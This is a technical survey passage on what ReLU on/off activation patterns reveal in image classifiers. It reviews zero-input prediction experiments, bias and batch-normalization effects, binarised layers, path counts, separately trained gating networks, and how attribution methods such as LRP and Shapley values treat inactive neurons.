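The second term averages to zero over many arrays of noise, but for a single array it is a random number whose standard deviation is the length of the vector Wc − Wk. The correct class loses its lead whenever this number is negative and larger in magnitude than bc − bk. Accuracy with noise is between 25.1% and 35.6%, roughly half the accuracy with zeros, so for many photographs the lead that b gives the correct class must be small relative to the weights in W.

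Noise can also correct an error. For the pattern "on, off" in the example network, the score with noise is 2n1 − 2n2 − 1, which has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. It is positive in about 36% of runs, so the input (1, 0) would get the right class that often with noise, but never with zeros.

### Networks without biases

A network without biases would output zero for every class in the zero-input test, because every term in the formula for b contains a bias. No class would then score highest, however informative the pattern was.

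Such networks can classify well. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) removed the biases from several kinds of network and described the effect on accuracy as surprisingly minor. They also showed that these networks satisfy F(αx) = α·F(x) for every α ≥ 0. If we fade a photograph to a thousandth of its strength, all the scores shrink by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. The activation pattern also stays the same, because no pre-activation changes sign. The scores all become equal only at α = 0, so an input of zeros is the only point on the path at which the prediction disappears.

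VGG16's zero-input result may depend on biases that the network hardly needs. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports the effect of setting all trained biases to zero in a set of ready-made classifiers. Among the networks without batch normalization, a step that rescales the values in a layer, only an older network called CaffeNet lost more than 1% in accuracy. This group included VGG16 and VGG19. A VGG16 without biases would therefore recognise photographs about as well as before, but its accuracy in the zero-input test would fall from 57.5% to the level of guessing, assuming that Han and colleagues used the same kind of VGG16.

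A low score in this test therefore doesn't show that a pattern contains little information about the class, although a high score shows that it contains some, because the empty image contains none.

### Other measurements of the constant term

Two groups measured the accuracy of b before Han and colleagues published APOP, though neither described this as prediction from a pattern. Li and colleagues split each prediction into W·x and b and checked how often each part alone gave the correct label. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 validation photographs and pretrained networks. They trained the networks for the other data sets themselves. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The LeNets and AlexNet are older, smaller networks.

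| Data set and network | Whole network | b alone | W·x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 70.3% | 50.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.7% | 58.9% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 78.7% | 63.5% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 79.1% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.2% | 87.6% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 84.7% | 62.2% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet5 | 75.4% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
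| MNIST, LeNet300 | 98.2% | 18.3% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 99.2% | 16.0% | 99.3% |

The ImageNet figures for b are within about two percentage points of those Han and colleagues obtained with zeros for the same three architectures. This is good evidence that the APOP result does not come from an error in one group's program, and that the derivation above correctly describes what the test measures.

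Li and colleagues also counted how often b alone gave a different label from the whole network. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, this happened for 42.3% of the photographs, so the two agreed on 57.7%. Since b was correct for only 50.3%, the two must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 7.4% of them. The constant term therefore reproduces some of the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Han and colleagues compared the output only with the correct labels, so their figures can't show this.

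The result on MNIST is the reverse of that on ImageNet. Using b alone is barely better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time, while W·x alone is about as accurate as the whole network. Yet Geng and colleagues proved for another MNIST network that a partial pattern can guarantee a prediction of 1, so patterns in digit classifiers can be highly informative even where the constant term is nearly useless. Measuring how much information the patterns contain would require training a separate classifier on them, because b is only one way of reading them.

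Li and colleagues trace the large constant term in modern image networks to batch normalization. During training, this step collects the mean μ and the variance σ² of the values it receives. Afterwards, it replaces each value x with:

γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The numbers γ and β come from training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The term β − γμ/√(σ² + ε) does not depend on x, so it acts as a bias even in networks whose convolutional layers have none. This term subtracts the scaled mean, so leaving out b also leaves out the subtraction of the mean at every layer. This probably explains much of the poor accuracy of W·x alone on ImageNet. The two MNIST networks have no batch normalization, which fits this explanation. However, they also differ from the ResNets in size and in the images they classify, and Li and colleagues did not train the same network with and without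 batch normalization to separate these causes.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) made a similar measurement earlier, in *Bias Also Matters*. They found that b was the weaker part on all three data sets they tested, whereas in the ResNets of Li and colleagues it was by far the stronger. On CIFAR-10, b alone was right for 62.2% of the images and W·x alone for 71.5%, compared with 90.9% for the whole network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 36.5%, 40.3% and 66.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, they were 24.6%, 76.1% and 94.7%.

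Wang and colleagues also trained networks without biases from the start. These reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 62.8% on CIFAR-100 and 94.1% on Fashion-MNIST, at most four percentage points below the networks with biases. All three would fail the zero-input test completely.

### Adding a ReLU to the mask

When Han and colleagues applied a ReLU on top of the mask, accuracy with zeros as input rose to within 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points of the original. ResNet152 reached 75.9%, compared with 61.2% without the extra ReLU and 77.0% on the photographs. The choice of input then made almost no difference, with each network's results for zeros, ones and noise within 0.9 percentage points of one another. Noise did slightly better than zeros in six of the eight networks. With noise, ResNet152 reached 76.2%, up from 35.6% without the extra ReLU.

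In this version, a neuron passes on m·max(0, z), where m is its entry in the mask and z is its pre-activation in the second run. It is therefore active only if it was active for the photograph and z is positive. This means the second run's pattern may leave out some neurons that were active in the recorded pattern, but it can't add any. With zeros as input, the output is the constant term for the second run's pattern rather than the recorded one.

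With the extra ReLU, the recorded pattern has no effect on the example network's output. For the input (0, 0), the pre-activations are 0 and −3, so both neurons output zero whatever the mask, and the score is always −1. The network therefore chooses class B every time, so (3, 2) now gets the right class and (1, 0) still gets the wrong one. The high accuracy on ImageNet again depends on the particular trained networks.

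The gain probably comes from keeping negative values out of the later layers. During training, these layers received only non-negative ReLU outputs, but without the extra ReLU they also receive negative values. The two versions use the same masks, weights and zeros, so the negative values account for the whole difference of 14.7 percentage points for ResNet152. If this explanation is right, the lower figures understate how well the network can use the pattern.

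Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern is a crucial part of an explanation and complements the actual values of the neurons. The near-original accuracy supports the claim that the pattern contains most of the information these networks need to choose a label. However, the experiment can't show whether that information comes from the inactive neurons or the active ones. Although only the recorded zeros constrain the second run in this version, a list of the neurons that were off also determines which neurons were on.

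### How much of the photograph the recording contains

Han and colleagues describe the networks as predicting "without receiving any input image". This is true only of the second run. The masks come from the photograph and are very detailed.

VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU outputs for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so its mask consists of 13.6 million ones and zeros. The photograph has 150,528 colour values, or about 1.2 million bits at the usual eight bits each. The mask is therefore about eleven times as large as the photograph, although many of its entries must be redundant. The first layer supplies 3.2 million entries, 64 for each pixel position. Each entry records whether a weighted sum over a patch of three by three pixels, plus a bias, was positive. Such a record may well be enough to reconstruct much of the photograph.

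The mask also contains results that the network computed in the first run. The last hidden layer of VGG16 has 4,096 neurons, whose on/off states depend on all the earlier processing. When the program imposes these states in the second run, it supplies a summary of the photograph just before the final step. APOP freezes every layer at once, so its results don't show whether the useful information is in the early layers, the late ones or both.

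The pooling positions add information beyond on/off states, because they show which of several active neurons had the highest output. VGG16 makes about 1.5 million of these choices for each photograph, each among four values. A ResNet has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, and makes about 200,000. The term "activation-pattern-only" is therefore not quite accurate for either family, and is less accurate for VGG. The VGG networks keep a larger share of their accuracy with zeros (80% to 84%, against 73% to 80% for the ResNets), but the two families differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to pooling.

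### Missing controls and replications

Han and colleagues varied the stand-in input and the extra ReLU, and separately replaced the values in one layer with ones and zeros. They report no test that separates the effect of the masks from that of the pooling positions. A simple test would freeze the masks but let each pooling step choose the largest value in the second run. If accuracy hardly changed, the on/off states would be enough without the recorded pooling positions.

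They also did not freeze only some of the layers. Freezing the first few layers and letting the rest run normally would show whether early on/off states are enough for the network to predict the class. Freezing only the last hidden layer would show how much of the accuracy comes from states that already summarise the result.

Another useful control would process a real photograph i with the mask from a different photograph j. The output is then Wj·xi + bj, and researchers could count how often the label follows the image and how often it follows the mask. The control needs a real photograph because, with zeros as input, the mask from j always gives the constant term bj. The runs with noise are a partial substitute, since they combine a mask with unrelated pixel values, but noise contains no competing object. Han and colleagues report no runs with exchanged masks. They also report none with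 masks that have the right number of active neurons in each layer but in random places, which would test whether the exact pattern matters.

Han and colleagues did not test untrained networks, which would help separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Their accuracy on ImageNet would be at chance with or without a mask, so the test would have to measure how often the frozen run gives the same label as the network's first run. The networks would also need random biases, because many networks start training with biases of zero, which would make the output for an empty image zero.

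No one appears to have published a replication of APOP on newer architectures since 2024. One may exist under another name, just as Li and colleagues measure the same quantity without using the term. Repeating the experiment on recent networks would also require changing the method, because many of them use smoother activation functions than ReLU. Li and colleagues handle such functions by multiplying each pre-activation by a scaling factor that gives the neuron's actual output. That factor can take any value, so recording it would preserve information about magnitudes that an on/off pattern leaves out. In networks with attention layers, researchers would also have to decide whether to freeze the attention weights, which depend on the input and are not on/off states either.

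## Replacing activation values with ones and zeros, and training gates separately

APOP freezes the patterns of all layers at once, so it can't show what a single layer's pattern contains. Whether that pattern still contains the information about the class is a separate question from whether the magnitudes of the layer's active neurons add anything. Some researchers have compared patterns directly or replaced a trained network's activation values with ones and zeros. Others have built networks in which one set of weights determines which neurons are active and another computes their values.

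### Comparing patterns directly

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, trained a ReLU network on MNIST and recorded which neurons in its last hidden layer were on for each image. They then classified the test images using only these patterns. For each test image, they found the images with the most similar patterns and took the most common label among them. This method, called k nearest neighbours, uses neither the magnitudes in that layer nor the network's output weights. It made 158 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 161 for the network itself.

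For colour photographs, they used maxout networks, in which neurons compete in small groups and only the largest value in each group passes to the next layer. The pattern then records which neuron won in each group. The table gives the share of test images each method got wrong:

| Data set | Network itself | Neighbours by winning values | Neighbours by all values before the competition | Neighbours by pattern |
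|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 37.5% | 41.4% | 43.6% |

The last three columns use the same kind of classifier, so comparing them shows what the magnitudes add. Accuracy with the pattern is 1.3 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points lower on CIFAR-100 than with the full set of values from which Srivastava and colleagues derived it. Compared with the winning values, accuracy is 1.7 and 6.1 points lower. The pattern therefore retains most of the class information in this layer, and magnitudes seem to matter more when there are more classes to tell apart. However, a record of winners is not quite the same as a record of which ReLU neurons are on.

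The class information in these patterns comes from training. When Srivastava and colleagues plotted the MNIST patterns as points on a two-dimensional map, those from a trained network formed ten clusters, one per digit, while those from the same layer of an untrained network showed no visible structure. The patterns also settled early in training. In the run they plotted, the average neuron changed state for about 20% of the images between one pass through the training data and the next, but this fell below 5% after about three passes.

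### Replacing the values in one layer

Nearest neighbours show what a separate classifier can find in a pattern, but not whether the rest of the network can use it. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024), Jung, Choi and colleagues report experiments from 2020 that tested this. They ran a trained network on an image as usual up to a chosen layer, then replaced that layer's outputs with ones and zeros. The remaining layers processed these values with their original weights. Unlike in APOP, the later neurons switched on or off according to their new inputs.

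A layer whose activations normally average 0.1 or 20 would pass on values of the wrong size if all its active neurons output 1. Jung and colleagues therefore multiply the ones by a scaling factor. They don't define its numerator, but the natural reading is:

scaled value = (on/off value) · (sum of the layer's activations) / (number of active neurons)

Every active neuron then outputs the average of the active neurons, and every inactive neuron still outputs zero. If they compute this average separately for each image, the replaced layer contains one magnitude as well as the pattern. In the example network, where s = 2·h1 − h2 − 1, the effect is:

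| Input | h1, h2 | Score and class | h1, h2 after replacement | New score and class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2, 0 | −0.6, B | 0.2, 0 | −0.6, B |
| (3, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, A | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, A |
| (3, 2) | 1, 2 | −1, B | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, A |

When only one neuron is active, the rescaling restores its exact value. With plain ones and zeros, the input (0.4, 0.2) would have a score of 1 and be misclassified. The other two inputs have the same pattern and the same total activation, and differ only in how that total is divided among the active neurons. The replacement removes this difference, so the two inputs become identical and one of them must be misclassified.

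The smaller networks that Jung and colleagues tested have five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, without biases or batch normalization. Hesse and colleagues showed that multiplying the values in such a network by a positive number multiplies all class scores by the same number. The rescaling therefore can't change the predicted class in these smaller networks. It matters for the ImageNet networks because their biases are suited to activations of a particular size.

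Jung and colleagues show the accuracy for each layer in a chart and describe it in words:

- On MNIST, the on/off values of the first and last layers contain, by their account, more than 90% of the information needed for classification.
- On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls in the middle layers and rises sharply in the last convolutional layer, where it comes close to that of the intact network.
- In VGG16 on ImageNet, accuracy fluctuates from layer to layer but is again high at the end.

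In the small networks, accuracy tended to be higher in layers where fewer neurons were active. One reason may be that the replacement changes only the active neurons, so it alters far fewer values in a layer with 10% of its neurons active than in one with 60%. High accuracy in a sparse layer may partly reflect this smaller number of changes, as well as the information in the layer's pattern of active and inactive neurons.

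Jung and colleagues point out that their accuracy figures are only a lower bound, because they don't retrain the network. The later layers were trained on graded values and may be unable to use the same information in the form of ones and zeros, so the low accuracy in the middle layers doesn't show that the patterns there lack information about the class.

Han and colleagues ran a similar test in the appendix to their paper on APOP. They set the activations of one layer to 1 where they were positive and to 0 elsewhere, apparently without rescaling. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed above chance whichever layer they chose, including the first. They take this as support for the view that the pattern is about as significant as the values. The result is much weaker than that, because chance on ImageNet is 0.1%, so a network could lose nearly all its accuracy and still exceed it.

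### Counting active paths

A one or a zero is a crude substitute for an activation, so Jung and colleagues also tried the neuron's path count, which still comes only from patterns but can take many values. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each layer, and it is active if every neuron on it is on and every weight along it is nonzero. A neuron's path count is the number of active paths that reach it.

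Counting the paths one by one would take too long, because their number multiplies with every layer. Instead, Jung and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and feed in an array of ones, while keeping the on/off states from the real image. Each neuron adds up the path counts of the active neurons that feed into it. A neuron that receives input from three active neurons with path counts of 4, 4 and 9 has a path count of 17. In a fully connected layer, all neurons would get the same count, so Jung and colleagues keep only connections whose weights exceed a threshold.

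A path count depends on the patterns of all earlier layers, while an on/off value describes one neuron. On MNIST, path counts gave higher accuracy than on/off values. On CIFAR-10 they were no better, and in some layers of VGG16 they were worse.

The mixed result makes sense if path counts don't track real activations. Jung and colleagues checked this by comparing path counts with the absolute size of the pre-activations, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. They describe the two as highly correlated for the MNIST network, but their table shows 0.40 in the second layer and values between −0.08 and 0.07 in the other four. On CIFAR-10, all five values are within 0.04 of zero. In the convolutional layers of VGG16, they range from −0.11 to 0.11.

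The values for post-activations are much higher, up to 0.92 in VGG16, but this is largely an artefact of inactive neurons, which have zero activation and zero open paths and so match in both rankings. The number of open paths to a neuron is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it responds, presumably because the weights along those paths vary in size and sign.

### Heatmaps from on/off values

Jung and colleagues also used patterns in an explanation method. They started from Grad-CAM, which produces a class activation map, a heatmap showing which regions of an image support a given class. The activations of a convolutional layer form one small map per filter. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to that filter, then adds up the results. Jung and colleagues replaced the activations with on/off values or path counts.

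One test removed pixels from the image, starting with either those the heatmap ranked highest or those it ranked lowest. A good heatmap should produce a large difference between the two orders. Ordinary activations did best, on/off values came close, and path counts did clearly worse.

For the other test, they joined four photographs into a square and asked whether the heatmap for one photograph's class was strongest in the right quarter. Across 20,000 trials, the share of correct answers was:

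| Network | Activations | On/off values | Path counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 95.9% | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| ResNet18 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% |

On/off values did best in all three networks, so activation magnitudes are not needed to find roughly where an object is. However, the task only required finding the correct quarter of an image, and the filter weights in the map are still graded numbers. Inactive neurons also receive no credit in the map, because their value of zero adds nothing to the sum. An explanation can therefore rely on the on/off pattern and still leave out inactive neurons.

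### Separating the gate from the value

In a ReLU neuron, the same weights decide whether the neuron is on and what it outputs. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave these two jobs to different weights. Their neuron has a gate vector u and a value vector w, and computes:

g(x) = (1 if u·x ≥ 0, otherwise 0) · (w·x)

If u and w are equal, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. If they differ, the neuron can also output negative numbers. For example, a neuron's gate could open whenever x1 exceeds x2, and the neuron could then output 5x2 − 7x1.

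The usual training method, gradient descent, cannot adjust u. It adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to a tiny change in that weight, and a tiny change in u almost never opens or closes the gate. Fiat and colleagues therefore set the gates at random and keep them fixed. Each neuron then contributes either a copy of the input or a row of zeros, and training only has to find the best weights for these numbers. For a network with one hidden layer, this amounts to linear regression, so the network is much easier to analyse than an ordinary ReLU network.

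Fiat and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a network with random gates can memorise any labels for m examples of d numbers each using roughly m/d neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to the minimum, because the network has d adjustable weights per neuron and needs about one weight per example. The best comparable guarantee they cite for ordinary networks requires m²/d neurons. They also proved that the best network with random gates does nearly as well as a ReLU network whose weights have moved little from their starting values.

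Memorising arbitrary labels is a different task from classifying new images. According to the later paper by Lakshminarayanan and Singh, ReLU networks did only slightly better than networks with random gates in experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Those networks had a single hidden layer, and both data sets are easy. Fiat and colleagues do not claim that the two kinds of network are equivalent.

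### Learned gates and retrained weights

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, extended the separation to deep networks by using two networks of the same shape, which both receive the image. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that determines which neurons are on. Each neuron in the value network multiplies its pre-activation by 1 if the matching neuron in the gating network is on, and by 0 if it is off. The value network's output is the prediction.

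The network's output can be written as a sum over paths, with the gates determining which paths are active. Each active path contributes the input at its start multiplied by all the weights along it, and inactive paths contribute nothing. In the example network, the weights on the path from x1 through h1 multiply to 1·2 = 2, and those on the path from x2 through h1 multiply to −1·2 = −2. If h1 is on and h2 is off, these two paths give 2x1 − 2x2, the variable part of the affine function for that pattern.

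Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the value network from scratch under several conditions. Random gates come from a gating network that never undergoes training. They still depend on the image, since each neuron switches according to its random weights. Learned gates come from an ordinary network that was trained first and then kept fixed. In a further condition, the gating and value networks learn at the same time. The networks for CIFAR-10 have four convolutional layers, with or without a final step that averages each filter's output over the image. SGD and Adam are two versions of gradient descent. The test accuracies were:

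| Data set, network and training method | Random gates | Learned gates, then fixed | Gates and values learned together | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
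| CIFAR-10, averaging, SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, averaging, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 80.3% |

In the last row, replacing random gates with learned ones raises accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, closing nearly the whole gap to an ordinary network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. The third row supports this conclusion less strongly, because learned gates close only about half the gap.

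They also took gates from an ordinary network at different stages of training and trained a new value network with each set. Accuracy was about 72% with gates taken after 10 of 60 passes through the data, and it rose at every later stage, reaching 79.4% with gates from the end of training. Gates therefore keep improving well after the first few passes, although Srivastava and colleagues found that few neurons change state after that point on MNIST. The two results are compatible because small changes in the pattern can still be useful and CIFAR-10 is a harder task than MNIST.

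When both networks learn together, Lakshminarayanan and Singh replace each gate's 1 or 0 with 1/(1 + e^(−4q)), where q is the pre-activation in the gating network, so that gradient descent can adjust the gates. A neuron with q = 0.1 then has a gate value of about 0.6, and one with q = −0.1 has a value of about 0.4. These values also indicate how close the neuron is to switching, which a pattern of ones and zeros leaves out, so the results with fixed gates are better evidence about on/off patterns.

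### A constant input and shuffled layers

In these experiments, the value network could still see the image. In Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, it receives an array of ones instead, during both training and testing. Everything it learns about a particular image must then come through the gates. The gates come from a network trained beforehand:

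| Data set and network | Ordinary network | Value network sees the image | Value network sees only ones | Only ones, layers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

Removing the image changes the result by at most 0.1 percentage points. With constant input, the gates alone come within 1.4 points of the ordinary network in every case.

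APOP also combines a recorded pattern with an input that contains nothing about the image, but it uses the original weights. Its accuracy therefore depends both on whether the pattern contains the class information and on whether weights trained on real images can extract it. Retraining the weights helps separate these two factors. When Li and colleagues used the constant term alone, ResNet18 lost 4.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the retrained ResNet-110 loses only 0.1 points. The two networks differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the accuracy lost with a frozen pattern comes from unsuitable weights rather than missing information. Retraining also lets the value network adapt to the negative values that open gates can pass on.

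An array of ones also suits networks without biases, because it gives the active paths nonzero values to carry. These networks always fail APOP's test with an array of zeros.

However, the retrained value network is a new network, so its accuracy shows that another network could recover the class from the pattern, but not how the original network reached its prediction. The value network also still passes graded numbers from layer to layer, although with the constant input these depend only on the gates and the weights. The magnitudes in the original network still influence the result, since they help determine which neurons in its later layers are on.

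For the last column of the table, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made a more drastic change. They reordered the gates across the layers of the value network, so that the third layer might use the gates of the first. They fixed the new order before training, and accuracy hardly changed. For the networks with four hidden layers, they averaged the results of all 23 possible reorderings.

Their explanation starts from the number of paths that are active for two images at once. Suppose that 3 neurons in the first hidden layer are on for both images, and 5 in the second. The number of shared active paths from any one input is then 3·5 = 15, and it stays the same if the two layers trade places. In general, if Gl(x) is the list of gates in layer l for the image x, the number for a fully connected network is:

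overlap(x, x′) = ⟨G1(x), G1(x′)⟩ · ⟨G2(x), G2(x′)⟩ · …

Each factor counts the neurons in one layer that are on for both images. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved in 2020 that, in an infinitely wide value network with fixed gates, the inputs affect training only through this overlap and their similarity to each other. When the input is an array of ones, only the overlap matters. The experiments suggest that networks of ordinary size behave in much the same way.

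A neuron that is off for both images adds nothing to their overlap. Its only effect is to close the paths that run through it, so in this theory two images are similar because of the neurons they both activate.

### Gates without a ReLU network behind them

One complication with learned gates is that the gating network is itself a full ReLU network, and the gates in its last hidden layer may already contain most of the information needed for the prediction. In *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) removed the ReLUs from the gating network, so each gate depends only on whether an affine function of the image is positive. They gave the value network an array of ones as input and trained both networks together, again with soft gates.

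The 2022 paper reports results for several versions of this design. A single linear layer computes the pre-activations for each set of gates in the shallow version, and a stack of linear layers computes them in the deep version. A third version adds max pooling, so its gating network is not fully linear.

| Network and data set | Shallow linear gates | Deep linear gates | Linear gates with max pooling | Ordinary ReLU network |
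|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 87.0% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 56.3% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 49.8% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 72.7% |

In the VGG-16 version, a deep linear network that classifies CIFAR-10 images without a value network reaches only 37.8% accuracy. When a linear network of the same kind only controls the value network's gates, accuracy is 87.0%. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't require gates that depend on a deep chain of earlier on/off decisions. That chain does contribute something, though, because accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still 10 to 12 percentage points lower with deep linear gates.

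How the value network combines the gates also matters. In the 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh averaged the predictions of 16 separate ReLU networks with one hidden layer each. The average scored about ten points lower than a value network shaped like VGG-16 with shallow linear gates. Both have 16 layers' worth of gates, each computed in a single linear step, but only the value network arranges the layers in sequence, so each path depends on many gates.

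### Why the results differ by layer

Jung and colleagues found that the pattern works best in the last layers and worst in the middle. This doesn't necessarily contradict the shuffling experiments, in which the order of the layers makes almost no difference, because the two kinds of test measure different things. When Jung and colleagues replace a middle layer, the layers after it have to process values they never received in training, and any errors can grow from one layer to the next. After the last convolutional layer, little processing remains and the network has already mostly separated the classes, so high accuracy there is less surprising.

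Shuffling changes only where the value network applies a set of gates. The gates from every layer are still present, and those from the last layer still reflect everything the gating network has computed, even when they control the first layer of the value network. The result therefore doesn't show that all layers are equally informative. Srivastava and colleagues found some evidence that they aren't. In a trained MNIST network, patterns from earlier layers also formed clusters by digit, but the clusters were looser.

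A direct comparison would replace one layer's values with its pattern, retrain only the layers after it, and repeat this for each layer. If accuracy recovered for the middle layers, the later weights would explain the drop that Jung and colleagues found. If it didn't, the magnitudes in those layers would contain class information that their patterns lack. This test would be especially useful on ImageNet, because the experiments with separately trained gates all use MNIST or the two CIFAR data sets, which have small images and at most 100 classes.

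## How standard attribution methods treat inactive neurons

Attribution methods divide a score among the neurons. Several common methods give every inactive neuron exactly zero, while others can give an inactive neuron some or even all of the credit. The result depends on what each method compares the neuron's output with.

In the example network, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) and s = 2·h1 − h2 − 1. The input (1, 0), where h2 is off and s is 1, illustrates both outcomes.

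### Gradients

The gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each input. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds one term to it:

(weight from the input) · (slope of the ReLU) · (weight into the score)

The slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. For x1, the term through h1 is 1·1·2 = 2 and the term through h2 is 1·0·(−1) = 0. The pre-activation of h2 is −2, so a tiny change in x1 can't activate it and doesn't affect the score through h2.

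The gradient with respect to h2's output is −1, because raising that output directly would lower the score. Many methods calculate a neuron's relevance by multiplying this gradient by the neuron's activation, which gives 2·1 = 2 for h1 and −1·0 = 0 for h2. Here h2's relevance is zero because its output is zero, not because of the slope of the ReLU.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, write the basic rule as:

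Ri = Σj [ zij / (Σk zkj + ε) ] · Rj, with zij = mi·wij

Here mi is the post-activation of neuron i, wij is its weight into neuron j of the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If neuron i is inactive, mi is 0, so every zij is 0 and so is Ri. In the example, h1 contributes 2 to the score and h2 contributes 0, so h1 receives all the relevance. The inputs x1 and x2 receive no relevance through h2 because h2 has none to pass back.

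Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that in ReLU networks this rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, provided that the denominators include the biases. For the path from x1 through h1, the relevance is:

(1·x1 / h1) · (2·h1 / s) · s = 2·x1

The values of h1 and s cancel, which leaves the gradient of 2 times x1.

Other versions of LRP also give inactive neurons zero relevance. One common version handles positive and negative contributions separately, and a contribution of zero belongs to neither group. Nam and colleagues' method subtracts an equal amount from the relevance of every active neuron, so that weak ones end up below zero, but it leaves inactive neurons unchanged. A neuron that outputs 0.01 can therefore receive negative relevance and rank below a neuron that outputs nothing.

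*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance for whole paths through a network. A path's relevance is a product of shares, one per step, and a neuron's relevance is the sum over all paths through it. An inactive neuron contributes a factor of zero to each of these products, apart from a small constant that some versions add for numerical stability. In an MNIST network, the relevance of pairs of neurons in different layers had a correlation of 0.95 with the effect of removing them. Part of this agreement may follow from how the two measures are defined. If removing a neuron means setting it to zero, any pair whose earlier neuron is inactive scores zero on both.

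Relevance can also be low when activation is high. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that the images that activate a filter most are not always those for which the network uses it most. To show what a filter does, they therefore select the images on which its LRP relevance is highest. Under LRP, a filter can't have relevance unless it is active, so any image on which it is inactive scores zero in this search.

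### Shapley values with a zero reference

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For a layer of n neurons, let F(C) be the score when the neurons in the set C keep their activations and all others in the layer are set to zero. The Shapley value of neuron j is the average change in the score when j joins a set:

φj = ΣC [ |C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(C with j) − F(C) ]

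The sum runs over all sets C that do not contain j. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) prove in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that φj is zero for every inactive neuron. They call such neurons "dead", but they mean only that the neurons are inactive for the given input. Their proof is that setting a neuron's activation to zero when it is already zero doesn't change the next layer's input, so F(C with j) equals F(C) for every C.

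In the example, F is −1 with neither neuron, 1 with h1 alone, −1 with h2 alone and 1 with both. Adding h1 always raises F by 2 and adding h2 never changes it, so their Shapley values are 2 and 0.

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute in a large layer, so Khakzar and colleagues use two approximations. One is the absolute value of the neuron's activation times its gradient. The other multiplies the activation by the average gradient as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. Both multiply by the neuron's activation, so they also give inactive neurons a score of zero.

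The proof covers sets of neurons within one layer. Suppose the network also had a neuron h3 = ReLU(0.5 − h1) in a second hidden layer. At (1, 0), h3 is off, but setting h1 to zero would switch it on with an output of 0.5. A Shapley value that compared sets drawn from both layers would therefore give h3 some credit, even with a reference of zero.

### The case for zero relevance

Deleting an inactive neuron leaves the prediction unchanged, and gradient times activation, LRP and the zero-reference Shapley value all accordingly give it zero attribution. This also keeps explanations short in networks where most neurons are off.

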